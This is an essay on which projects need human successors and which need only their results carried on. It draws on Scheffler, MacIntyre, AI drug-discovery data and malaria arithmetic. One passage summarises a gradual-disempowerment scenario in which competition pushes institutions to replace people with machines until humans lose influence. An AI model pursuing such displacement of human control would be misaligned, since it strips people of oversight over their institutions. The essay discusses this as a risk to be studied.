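# Projects That Need Human Successors and Projects That Need Only Their Results Carried On

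## Two kinds of project, and two ways AI could take them over

Medical research, the replanting of a forest, a school of painting and the revival of a language all take longer than one working life, so the people who work on them count on others to continue. Some projects are result projects, which aim at an outcome, such as a cure or a bridge, and succeed fully whoever brings it about. Others are participation projects, which aim at an activity that people keep up, such as a craft, a rite or a scholarly community, and fail if no people take them over. As long as people did all the work, the difference seldom mattered in practice, because the successors who delivered the results also kept the activity alive. It matters more now that AI systems can do research, write music and prove theorems.

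The staff of a laboratory looking for a cure for cancer may spend whole careers on one step and retire before any patient benefits, so they need a successor, but it is less clear that the successor must be a person. AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026), from the American Association for Cancer Research, discusses whether AI agents can do cancer research in their own right, and describes research groups that are testing "co-scientists", agents meant to think through scientific questions alongside researchers. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade publication, reported on two such systems. Researchers tested one, Co-Scientist, on finding existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The other, Robin, combines agents that search the literature with an agent that interprets laboratory results and proposes the next experiment. If a system like this found the cure next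 year, researchers who had spent twenty years on the problem might feel cheated, but patients would still get better and the laboratory's project would have succeeded.

The Auckland Boys' Choir has been running for 55 years and had nine members at its lowest point after the pandemic, according to *Auckland Boys' Choir is battling*, a report from New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ. It takes boys between eight and 13 whose voices have not broken, so it has to replace its entire membership every few years. Its manager, Tejas Lamb, who is trying to bring it back to full strength, sang in it as a boy. The Rhymney Silurian Male Choir in Wales had 22 singers in May 2022, down from 80 or 90, according to Nation.Cymru's *‘Choir will die without new members’* (2022). Its secretary, Bernard Jenkins, warned that the end of the choir would also end a local tradition of male voice singing that went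 back to the nineteenth century. Software that reproduced the sound of ninety Welsh tenors and basses would not have helped Jenkins, because he needed new singers.

### The asteroid and the infertile world

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler used two imagined catastrophes in *The Afterlife* (2012), his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, to examine how far present projects depend on the existence of later people. Scheffler does not believe that anyone survives death. He uses "afterlife" to mean the continued life of others after one's own death, which most people take for granted, and calls it the "collective afterlife" where he needs to distinguish it from the religious idea.

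In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you will live out a normal life span, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He expects that most people would feel what he calls, with deliberate understatement, "profound dismay", and that many would wonder whether to go on with what they were doing. He thinks few would shrug off the asteroid because they would be dead by then, or weigh the loss of joy and friendship against the end of torture and genocide to decide whether the news was good or bad.

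The asteroid is an imperfect test, though, because it also kills everyone you love who is still alive. So Scheffler takes a second case, the infertility scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. No identifiable person comes to any harm. People live out their lives, and the human race ends with the last of them. Scheffler concedes that some of the distress would still be for particular groups and traditions, but he thinks the end of humanity as such would weigh heavily on everyone. He finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread, institutions would decay, and people would stop seeing a point in much of what they did.

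Scheffler calls this assumption the afterlife conjecture. It holds that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, stop seeing reason to engage in many familiar pursuits, and become emotionally detached from them. He assumes this without trying to prove it, and nobody has lived through the situation it describes. The conjecture also has exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square would matter as much as it did before, because it matters only within the game.

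Scheffler doubts that the last generation's gloom would simply be fear of growing old with no one to look after them. He supposes that caregiving robots keep everyone comfortable in their final years, and he finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. This is an early picture of machines doing necessary work to everyone's satisfaction while something else is still missing. He also doubts that the shock of disappointed expectations explains the gloom, because people who had always known they were the last generation might never have gained any confidence in their activities.

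Scheffler supposes that people in the infertile world could take a drug that made them believe, falsely, that humanity would go on. He thinks they would not see this as a way of making their work worthwhile again. If he is right, they take the value of the work to depend on what actually happens later, not just on their confidence about it. Scheffler allows that they could be wrong about this. In *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, Travis Timmerman takes up this difference between how people would react and how they ought to. Timmerman grants that projects meant to benefit future people would lose much of their value, but argues that most people mainly pursue projects for the benefit of those already alive, and that anyone who lost a future-oriented project could make up for it with others that mean as much. That is some comfort for a person choosing what to do next, but it doesn't help the project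 that the person gave up, and the choir secretary in Rhymney was concerned only with the fate of the choir.

### Why cancer research is vulnerable

Scheffler's leading example is cancer research, which he says would suffer from an early end to humanity for two reasons. A cure may be a long way off, so people would be much less likely ever to find it. And a cure is valuable because it would spare large numbers of people suffering and death over a long time, so even one found tomorrow would do its good only briefly. Either feature is enough to make a project vulnerable. Much research in science and technology has one or both, as do many political campaigns, building projects and efforts to protect the environment.

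A sceptic will call this a truism, because nobody goes on pursuing a goal that they know is out of reach, and the scenarios merely put some goals out of reach. Scheffler accepts this point about instrumental rationality but says that it misses how surprising the ordinary case is. Researchers work contentedly towards a cure that they don't expect to arrive before they die. Their own deaths don't make the goal any less attractive, but the death of everyone else would ruin it.

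The reply works as a point about motivation, but it doesn't refute the sceptic's plain explanation, which is the informative one for cancer research. The project needs future patients and somebody or something to finish the research. Neither of Scheffler's two reasons concerns who does that research. If a machine found a cure next year, success would be close, and if humanity continued, the benefits would go on for centuries. On his analysis the project would then be thriving, even with no human researchers left in it.

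Scheffler is much less sure about scholarship and art. A poem usually has no practical goal that extinction could thwart, but poets write with real or imagined readers in mind, and in the doomsday scenario there would soon be no readers left. He asks whether historians, anthropologists and theoretical physicists would all carry on as before, and answers, "Perhaps, but the answer is not obvious." In his second lecture he imagines a historian who loses heart for a planned study of Bulgarian military history, and a political philosopher who can no longer see the value of another article on John Rawls. They may be making a mistake, since the work might be just as good as ever, or they may have discovered that its value always depended, more than they had realised, on its place in a continuing human history. Scheffler is drawn to both answers and does not choose between them.

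Later writers have not settled it either. Roman Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, counts making art among the activities that seem safest, because people find it fulfilling in itself, but points out that even somebody working out the perfect drum solo with no plan to share it tends to have an audience in mind. Timmerman gives an example that supports the other side. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the visitors will not discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will see the sculpture and enjoy it exactly as much as she had expected, so Timmerman thinks it would be misguided of her to value the work any less. Timmerman admits that reasonable people disagree about this, and a sculptor who also cared about the future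 of sculpture probably would. But the example does show that Alice needs an audience for her work, and she already has one.

We cannot use the two catastrophes to draw that kind of distinction, because extinction simultaneously removes the patients a cure would help, the readers a poem would have and the apprentices a workshop would train. A project that loses its point in the infertile world must have needed some of these people, but the scenario does not show which.

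### Two questions to ask of a project

Aristotle drew a distinction that partly captures the difference between these two kinds of project. At the beginning of *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that some ends are activities, while others are products apart from the activities that produce them. The end of medicine is health, for example, and the end of shipbuilding is a vessel. Where there is a separate product, he thinks it is by nature better than the activity. Later in the work, he contrasts making, which has an end other than itself, with acting, since good action is its own end.

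Result projects fit Aristotle's account of making well. Participation projects fit his account of acting only loosely, because he is concerned there with a person who acts well and does not ask whether anybody will carry on afterwards. He also counts every art as a kind of making. But a boatbuilder who takes apprentices so that people will go on building wooden boats by hand, however good factory boats become, is not working only for the sake of the boats.

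Two questions sort such cases better:

- If a machine delivered the outcome tomorrow, would the project have succeeded?
- If the outcome were secure but no person took up the work, would the project have failed?

The answers are yes and no for the cancer laboratory, and no and yes for the choir. Even if the cathedral had splendid music from loudspeakers every Sunday, the choir would still have closed. The other two pairs of answers also occur.

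| Kind of project | Machine delivers the outcome: success? | Outcome secure, nobody takes up the work: failure? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result project | Yes | No | Finding a cure for cancer |
| Participation project | No | Yes | Keeping a choir going |
| Personal achievement | No | No | Swimming the English Channel |
| Mixed case | Yes, for one of its aims | Yes, for another | Medicine as a whole |

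A personal achievement is a project whose point is that a particular person does it. A woman who sets out to swim the Channel gains nothing if a boat makes the crossing for her. She may like the idea of successors, but her swim does not fail if nobody ever swims the Channel again. A mixed project can seem both to need human successors and not to need them, because it has more than one aim. Medicine aims at health, which a machine could deliver. For many practitioners, it also aims to maintain a profession of people who care for the sick, which a machine could not do by itself.

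The questions are about the project, so the feelings of the people in it are uncertain evidence. If an AI system finds the cure first, a researcher may lose a career, a prize and much of their self-respect. Those losses are real, but the laboratory's project has still succeeded. The researcher may also have had other aims all along. Wanting a cure to exist, wanting to be the one who finds it, and wanting young scientists to learn how to look for it are different aims, and one person can easily have all three without ever needing to tell them apart.

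Much also depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome of the choir is music in the cathedral, a good recording delivers it. Most choir members would reject that description. I suspect a few would be wrong to, because members who would happily disband once a decent sound system arrived were running a result project all along. For the rest, the outcome includes people singing, and no machine can supply that on their behalf.

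Altshuler's example of home brewing shows how an activity can move from one kind to another. A person may start brewing because they enjoy experimenting and like the taste of the beer. It is harder to imagine someone becoming passionate about the craft without any wish for others to continue it. Scheffler explains such wishes through tradition, which he describes as a way of preserving what people value beyond any one lifetime, and Alasdair MacIntyre through practices, which are complex shared activities with their own standards of excellence.

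### What later people do, and what AI could do in their place

Scheffler lists projects that an infertile world would threaten, including cancer research, creative work with an imagined public, and activities that sustain a tradition. Each needs something different from later people, who can be beneficiaries whom the project helps, an audience that receives and judges the work, or participants who carry it on.

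The roles require very different things of people. A patient can benefit from a drug without knowing that anyone discovered it. A reader has to understand the poem, at least a little, and may decide that it is bad. A participant has to learn the work and care about doing it properly. Altshuler gives an example of each of two roles when explaining Simone de Beauvoir's view that people act in the hope that others will take up their projects: engineers build bridges hoping that others will use them, and rabbis study and teach the Talmud hoping that others will continue to do so. One person can also hold several roles in turn. Lamb was a participant in the Auckland choir as a boy, and now, as its manager, he looks for new participants.

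AI-run succession, in which AI carries on projects that people used to carry on, affects beneficiaries, audiences and participants differently depending on its form. In a takeover of the work, people live on, but AI does the work and delivers the results. The project still has human beneficiaries and audiences but no longer has human participants. The AI co-scientists in today's cancer laboratories have not yet taken over the work as long as they work alongside researchers, though a laboratory could reach a takeover by small steps.

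*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a takeover could happen without anyone deciding on it. In this scenario, competition pushes firms, governments and producers of culture to replace people with more capable or cheaper machines, and those that resist lose their place to those that do not. Humans gradually lose influence without any coordinated grab for power by the machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes this process as a drift in which institutions slowly cease to serve human interests.

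In the other form, replacement, no people remain, and AI systems carry on what people began. John Danaher describes a hopeful version in which people deliberately create "artificial offspring", beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities, who could help to provide a collective afterlife. Replacement removes human participants, beneficiaries and audiences at once, as the asteroid does, but it leaves behind something that might fill some of their places. An AI system might sing or listen to singing, though it is debatable whether that would count as carrying on a choir. The cancer patient's place is harder to fill, because if machines finished the research on leukaemia after the last human had died, there would be nobody left to treat.

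## The view that results are enough

Supporters of the view that results are enough hold that many human projects exist for the sake of their outcomes, and that such a project needs nothing more once someone or something delivers its outcome. They start from cases like a leukaemia patient who wants to be rid of the disease. She may be curious whether her drug came from a professor, a rival company or a machine, but it will work equally well in each case.

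Terms from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) make the claim more exact. Nagel calls a reason agent-neutral if you can state it in full without mentioning the person who has it, and agent-relative if you cannot. The fact that leukaemia kills people is an agent-neutral reason for anyone to want a cure. The fact that a haematologist would be the one to discover the cure is an agent-relative reason, and only she has it. Governments and charities that pay for laboratories appeal to agent-neutral reasons, which a machine's discovery would serve just as well.

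Suppose a machine finds a fully effective malaria vaccine next year, and the director of a research institute locks it away for five years so that her staff can finish their own. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so about three million people would die during the delay. Hardly anyone would defend her, and her own staff would probably be among the first to object. The needs of the sick outweigh whatever the staff lose when a machine finds the vaccine before they do. Medical researchers already accept a milder form of this principle. In 2011 the board overseeing HPTN 052, a trial of early HIV treatment in 1,763 couples, learned that early treatment had cut transmission between partners by 96 per cent. The researchers released the result about four years ahead of schedule and offered the drugs to every infected participant, although this spoiled the comparison they had set out to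 make.

Scientists are also used to leaving their work to strangers. Max Weber told students in Munich in 1917 that every scientific achievement is meant to be surpassed, and added, "We cannot work without hoping that others will advance further than we have." Weber meant other people, and one argument for human successors is that they care about the work as its founder did. But founders of result projects don't usually insist on that. A cancer treatment is still complete if the drug company that finished it cared only about its share price.

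### A project that finished

Edward Jenner, the English physician who tested vaccination against smallpox in 1796, wrote in 1801 that "the annihilation of the Small Pox" must be the final result of the practice. He died in 1823 with the disease still common. In 1967, when smallpox was killing perhaps two million people a year, the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign. Its teams searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them, which took far less vaccine than immunising whole populations. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. A commission of scientists certified the eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it in May 1980.

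Jenner's project has had no successors for more than forty years because it doesn't need any. Smallpox is gone, so countries no longer vaccinate against it routinely, and younger doctors have never seen a case. Losing its successors would be a catastrophe for a choir or a language, but the goal of smallpox vaccination was to make further vaccination unnecessary.

Some results, such as the eradication of smallpox, last only while somebody looks after them. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died of smallpox after catching it from a laboratory's stock of the virus, and two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep samples. But only the result matters in the work of looking after them too, and a reliable machine could do it.

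Smallpox would be just as extinct if robots had done the vaccinating, though Jenner might have minded and people describe the eradication campaign as a human triumph.

### What thirty years are worth

A simple sum gives the value of a cure. Add up, over the years after delivery, the number of people it helps in each year multiplied by the benefit to each of them:

V = Σ Nₜ × bₜ, for every year t from T to H

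Here T is the year of delivery, H is the last year counted, Nₜ is the number of people helped in year t, and bₜ is the benefit to each. The sum has no term for who made the discovery, so the discoverer can affect it only through T, by being faster or slower.

WHO's *World malaria report 2025* put deaths from malaria in 2024 at about 610,000. If human researchers would take 40 years to deliver a vaccine that ends malaria deaths altogether, and AI would take 10, the 30-year difference would come to 18 million lives at a rounded 600,000 deaths a year, with each death prevented counting as one unit of benefit. Forty years is not an absurd guess for people working alone, since scientists created RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, in 1987, and WHO recommended it for wide use in 2021.

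The table carries the count to a hundred years and adds cases in which replacement happens, so that no people remain.

| Who finishes the vaccine | Delivery | When humanity ends | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Year 40 | Not within the century | 36 million |
| AI | Year 10 | Not within the century | 54 million |
| AI | Year 10 | Year 20 | 6 million |
| AI | Year 10 | Before year 10 | 0 |
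| AI | Tomorrow | Today | 0 |

In the last two rows every Nₜ is zero, so the value is zero too, however early the vaccine comes and however good it is. Scheffler makes the same point when he remarks that a cure for cancer would do good only briefly if humanity ended soon. Result projects therefore need beneficiaries even if they don't need human workers.

The figure of 18 million holds only if malaria deaths would stay constant without the new vaccine, and they may not. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) puts that country's malaria deaths at around 3,500 in 2024 and just under 2,000 in 2025, a fall of 44 per cent from the measures already in use. If deaths worldwide fell by 5 per cent a year without the new vaccine, delivering it 30 years sooner would save about 5.6 million people, which is still a huge number. But finding a vaccine is only part of delivering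 one. Malaria is already curable, and many of those who die of it do so because treatment reaches them late or never.

The calculation also shows how much risk the speed could justify. Eighteen million is about one 450th of the people now alive. If hurrying the vaccine brought a chance that size of killing everyone, the expected deaths would cancel the expected gain, even without counting people not yet born. A faster route to many cures would justify more risk, but everyone's life would still be at stake.

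The beneficiaries don't have to be human. Rinderpest, a cattle plague that governments declared eradicated in 2011, also killed wild buffalo and wildebeest. After cattle around the Serengeti were vaccinated, the number of wildebeest there grew from about 250,000 in the early 1960s to more than a million by the late 1970s. The wildebeest would keep benefiting even if people disappeared.

### How much sooner?

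The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into five to ten. At that tenfold rate, forty years of malaria research would take four. The five to ten years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, meaning systems that surpass Nobel laureates in most relevant fields and work on their own for days or weeks, in millions of copies. He thought this could happen as early as 2026, or take much longer.

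Not much of this has reached patients so far. No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a website that follows such drugs through trials. A new drug normally passes through small safety trials in phase I, a first test of whether it works in phase II, and a large comparison in phase III. Three candidates have reached phase III or gone beyond it:

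| Medicine | Condition | Stage in late 2026 | Size of phase III | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Plaque psoriasis | Under FDA review, decision due by March 2027 | 693 and 1,108 people | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% at week 16, against 11–13% on placebo |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Phase III, first patient dosed in September 2026 | About 320 people | In phase IIa, lung capacity up 98.4 mL on the top dose, down 20.3 mL on placebo |
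| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Two phase III trials under way | 786 people planned in each | Phase III results due in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib has the strongest results but the weakest claim to the label. AJMC (2026) reports that between 52 and 61 per cent of patients improved by at least 90 per cent on the standard psoriasis severity score. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that, in a direct comparison with an existing pill, Sotyktu, 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, against 14 per cent on Sotyktu. But Nimbus discovered the drug by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and it targeted a protein that researchers already knew. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I ...".

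Rentosertib is a much clearer case, because AI chose its target, a protein called TNIK, as well as designing the molecule. The evidence for it is thin so far. Insilico Medicine (2026) describes a phase IIa trial that had 71 patients, lasted 12 weeks and mainly tested safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that the researchers split the patients equally among three doses and a placebo, so each group had about 18. A difference of nearly 120 mL is promising in a disease that steadily reduces lung capacity, but with groups that small, chance could account for a good part of it.

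The drug's timetable is more informative for Amodei's forecast. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes a drug that went from target to candidate in about 18 months. Insilico says this stage usually takes two and a half to four years. The company identified TNIK at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, according to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). So AI perhaps shortened by one to three years a process that would still take nearly eleven. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the candidate stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

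Most drugs also fail in clinical trials. According to rough FDA figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI, 70 per cent of drugs get through phase I, 33 per cent of those get through phase II, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder get through phase III, so six or seven in every hundred pass all three. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in phase I, but that the advantage may not last into later trials. Even a perfect record in phase I would raise the total only to between eight and ten in every hundred, while doubling the success rate in phase II would raise it to about thirteen.

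The physician and biotech writer David Shaywitz co-wrote a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that also found that improvement would matter most in phase II. He and his colleagues call the evidence of clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz (2026) explains in *AI in Drug R&D* that AI improves quickly where feedback is fast, cheap and trustworthy, as in writing code, but a drug is judged by whether patients get better, and they get better or worse at the pace of their disease. No amount of computing will make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster so that researchers can learn sooner whether a treatment worked.

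Amodei anticipated this objection. He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that better drugs would need less testing. He has a point, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug twice as strong needs about a quarter as many. Smaller trials fill faster, but they still have to last long enough for the outcome to appear, which for rentosertib means a year per patient.

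The medicines in the table are also a poor test of what AI can do now. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and TNIK came out of Insilico's software in 2019, so the 2026 trials test the AI of six or seven years ago. Drugs that today's far stronger systems find will take years to produce a comparable record. Ray Dogum, a trade editor who is optimistic about the technology, is "highly doubtful" in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, because too much of biology is still unknown. His doubt is compatible with much of what Amodei forecast, and probably no one can settle the question before the early 2030s.

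Some advocates of AI already use the forecast to argue that slowing AI development would delay life-saving medicines. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) answer in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that rhetoric is no substitute for results. If results are enough, the advocates are making the right kind of argument, because each year of delay to the imagined vaccine means 600,000 more deaths. But the argument succeeds only if faster AI development leads to earlier delivery, and so far most of the wait has come after discovery. It also assumes that there will still be patients to treat.

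Drugs also have to be tested on people, even if machines invent them from start to finish. Before any patient took rentosertib in a trial, 78 healthy volunteers took part in a phase I study.

### Results that help nobody

Some projects aim at something other than a cure. An astronomer may want a complete map of the galaxy, and an architect may want a building to be beautiful. If such things are good even when they benefit no one, then the sum in the malaria example leaves something out, and AI systems could go on producing value after the last human has died.

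G. E. Moore put the case for beauty in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever lived in or ever could. One is as beautiful as they can make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and the other is the ugliest they can conceive, "simply one heap of filth". Moore held that even though nobody would ever enjoy or hate either one, it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and we ought to produce it if we could. He was answering Henry Sidgwick, who had written in *The Methods of Ethics* that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it.

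Moore's example excludes any spectator, but a reader who imagines the two worlds becomes one. A reader who prefers the mountains may really prefer looking at mountains. Moore could fairly answer that people often judge places they will never see, as when they want a sealed cave to stay unspoiled. But the cave is in a world with people, some of whom might care about it, so it doesn't isolate beauty as the argument requires.

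Later in the same book, Moore conceded that the mere existence of beauty has a value "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of it. By the time of his *Ethics* (1912), he thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. Even on his 1903 view, a composer in an infertile world who learned that machines would go on producing symphonies on an empty planet could take comfort only in a value close to nothing.

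W. D. Ross went further in *The Right and the Good* (1930), writing that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. Environmental philosophers have argued the opposite. Richard Routley (1973) imagined the last man on earth destroying every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley thought most people would condemn him, even though no other human being is left to suffer from what he does. They probably would, but the example differs importantly from Moore's because animals and plants have lives that can go well or badly. Like the wildebeest, and unlike a sunset, they could be beneficiaries.

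Knowledge is a harder case than beauty, because a discovery seems to remain a discovery when nobody is thinking about it. Karl Popper argued in *Objective Knowledge* (1972) that a book of logarithms printed by a computer and never read would still contain knowledge, provided that somebody could in principle understand it. His argument was only that such knowledge exists, and it could exist without being worth anything. Ross counted knowledge as good in itself, but he meant a state of mind, so on his account a library of true theorems with no possible reader has no value of that kind. Proofs that machines kept finding after the last mathematician had died would have that value only if the machines understood them.

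## The view that a practice needs people to practise it

The sum for the malaria vaccine rightly leaves out the people who do the research. The same sum would be badly wrong for the Rhymney choir, because much of the good a choir does goes to its singers. The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known account of goods like this. He called the activities that provide them practices, and his account gives a reason to think that machines could produce everything a practice produces and still leave people worse off.

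### What counts as a practice

MacIntyre, in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an extract from his book *After Virtue*, packs his definition into one long sentence. It has five parts:

- A practice is a "coherent and complex form of socially established cooperative human activity". Throwing a football with skill is too simple to count, but the game of football counts. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), which builds one approach to AI ethics on this definition, explains the cooperation as negotiation, since the people involved have to work out their goods, standards and procedures together.
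- People achieve goods through it that are internal to the activity, which means that they cannot get them by doing something quite different.
- They achieve those goods while trying to meet standards of excellence. Trying is enough for some of the reward, and MacIntyre thinks that even fairly poor violinists can have it.
- The standards partly define the activity. Someone who arranges chess pieces in pretty patterns is not playing chess badly, because they are not playing chess.
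- Over time, the effort extends both what people can do and their idea of what the activity is for. Nobody in Newton's day was looking for a theory of what holds an atomic nucleus together.

MacIntyre counts chess, football, farming, architecture, painting, music, physics and the work of the historian as practices, but not tic-tac-toe, bricklaying or planting turnips. He does not argue for each example. The last part of the definition best explains why tic-tac-toe is excluded, because two players who have learned to force a draw cannot get any better at it. Planting turnips is only one of a farmer's many techniques, and the farmer also has to judge what the soil can bear and what sort of farm to hand on. For MacIntyre, a practice is never just a set of technical skills, even if people enjoy using them.

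MacIntyre's definition of a practice uses the word "human" three times, in "human activity", "human powers" and "human conceptions". He was not writing about machines, so the wording cannot settle whether AI systems could have practices of their own, but it does make clear that he was describing human goods.

### The child who plays for sweets

MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who does not particularly want to learn but badly wants sweets. He offers the child 50 cents' worth for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The sweets give the child a reason to play and to win, but also every reason to cheat if cheating works. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually find other reasons in chess itself, in its special kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity.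 A child who plays for those reasons and still cheats is cheating only himself or herself.

The sweets are an external good, as money, status and prestige are for adults. Chess can bring such things, but there are always other ways to get them. The goods that the child discovers later are internal because nobody can say what they are without talking about chess or a game very like it, and because only people with experience of playing can recognise them. MacIntyre concludes that people without that experience are not competent to judge internal goods.

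The two kinds of good also differ in who benefits from them. External goods usually belong to somebody, and the more one person has, the less there is for others. MacIntyre thinks that achieving internal goods enriches everyone in the practice, as it did when J. M. W. Turner changed the painting of the sea and when W. G. Grace found new ways to bat in cricket.

A child with a chess program on a hidden phone could collect the sweets every week and never find out what chess is like. Computers have played better than any human for many years, and people still play. So the program does not stop anyone from having the internal goods, but it does make it easier to get the sweets without them.

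### Institutions and their products

MacIntyre distinguishes practices, such as chess, physics and medicine, from the institutions that house them, such as chess clubs, laboratories, universities and hospitals. Institutions have to raise money, and they hand out money, power and status as rewards. MacIntyre accepts this because no practice lasts long without an institution. But the people who run institutions must always attend to these external goods, which leaves the ideals of the practice vulnerable to what he calls "the acquisitiveness of the institution". He thinks practices can resist it only if enough of the people in them are just, brave and truthful.

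AI makes that resistance harder, because institutions earn most of their external goods by supplying products. A publisher sells books, and a laboratory wins grants for its findings. If a machine makes the same product more cheaply, the institution can keep its income without the practitioners. This can happen even if nobody in charge is especially greedy.

In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) expect institutions to start describing a practice that served several purposes as if it existed only for its most visible output, though they do not use MacIntyre's terms. They draw on the philosopher Albert Borgmann's 1984 account of the hearth. A household with a hearth chopped and carried wood, tended the fire and gathered round it. Once central heating supplied the warmth, all of that looked like an inefficient way to heat a room.

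Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also see a less obvious route. The editors of a journal may find that they can no longer tell how much of a paper its authors wrote. Checking takes a lot of work and is never conclusive, so the editors give up and judge only the paper. Over time, they stop thinking it matters whether the authors did the thinking. This prediction is supported by examples, not measurements, but there is a good reason for it. Editors, teachers and employers notice immediately when they can no longer learn anything about an author from a text. A beginner who never learns to think by writing may not notice for years, and has much less say in how the institution responds.

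Giarmoleo, García Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Virtuous Organizations in the Age of AI*, apply MacIntyre's scheme to organisations that use AI, and do not conclude that the technology must corrupt them. They think people with practical wisdom can balance effectiveness against "relational goods" such as trust, cooperation and mutual recognition, though they worry about cases such as a care robot that draws a nurse's attention away from the patient. But people work alongside the machines in the organisations they discuss, so their optimism is little evidence about what would happen if AI took over the work and left no practitioners to do the balancing.

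### The painter's two goods

MacIntyre's longest example, European portrait painting from the late Middle Ages to the eighteenth century, shows that the work does not divide neatly, with AI supplying the external goods and people all the internal ones.

The external goods in this case are fame, money, social standing and sometimes influence at court. MacIntyre explains the internal goods through a short history. In medieval paintings of saints the face was an icon, and nobody asked whether St Peter had really looked like that. Some Flemish and German artists of the fifteenth century then painted faces whose heavy eyelids and lines around the mouth clearly belonged to particular people. Rembrandt combined the two approaches, making realistic likenesses that were also a new kind of icon. MacIntyre borrows George Orwell's remark that at 50 everyone has the face he deserves, and says that painters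 from Giotto to Rembrandt learned to show that deserved face at any age.

He finds two kinds of internal good in this history. One is the excellence of the products, which for him covers both how well the painters performed and how good each portrait is. The other is "the good of a certain kind of life", which painters discover as they try to paint well. Painting may fill only a small part of someone's life or, as it did for Gauguin, push out almost everything else.

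A machine could supply something like the excellence of the portrait. Suppose that an image system, better than any yet made, revealed a sitter's character as fully as Rembrandt did. People who had learned to look at portraits could see how good the picture was before they knew where it came from. But MacIntyre says that we have to understand excellence in painting historically, so the picture would have only something like that excellence. Rembrandt's portraits are partly a response to the icon and to the Flemish likeness. Machine portraits could join the same history if painters studied them and painted differently afterwards, just as later painters worked from Turner's seascapes. If nobody painted any more, the machine portraits would still be fine pictures, but the history of painting would have ended.

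The painters' performance is harder to classify, because a machine might perform superbly without any painter having performed well. Machines cannot supply the painter's life, since software can produce ten thousand portraits overnight without anyone spending an hour learning to see a face. Machines can therefore deliver some goods internal to a practice, such as the portrait, but not others, such as the experience of painting it.

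*What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (2026) ends with an exchange between an imagined Skeptic, who says that people grow by making things, and an imagined Enthusiast, who replies that a good tool can shorten the process without leaving the maker out of it. The Enthusiast's test is whether the process still changes the person who goes through it. A painter who lets software block in the background would probably pass, while someone who types "portrait of my aunt" and picks the third result probably would not. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour cite a similar contrast from the philosopher Bernard Suits, in which a climber who uses ropes has still climbed the mountain, unlike a passenger who arrives by helicopter. Many cases fall in between, and no formula will settle in every case how much of the work a painter can hand over and still be living a painter's life.

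### The argument

MacIntyre did not apply the example to machines, but it supports an argument about them:

1. Some goods of a practice consist in taking part in it, as the good of the painter's life does.
2. Only people who take part can have those goods.
3. Machines can deliver the products of a practice, but they cannot take part on anyone's behalf.
4. In a takeover of the work, machines deliver the products and people stop taking part.
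5. So a takeover of the work deprives people of those goods, even if every product improves.

An American example illustrates the third premise. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Automated scripts submitted millions of comments, some in the names of citizens who had not written them. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour consider a much better substitute, a language model that produces exactly what a particular citizen would have said. The regulator would then have the citizen's full argument, but the citizen would still have had no part in making the policy. The case fits MacIntyre's account of a practice, since he says that ancient and medieval thinkers generally counted the making and sustaining of communities as one.

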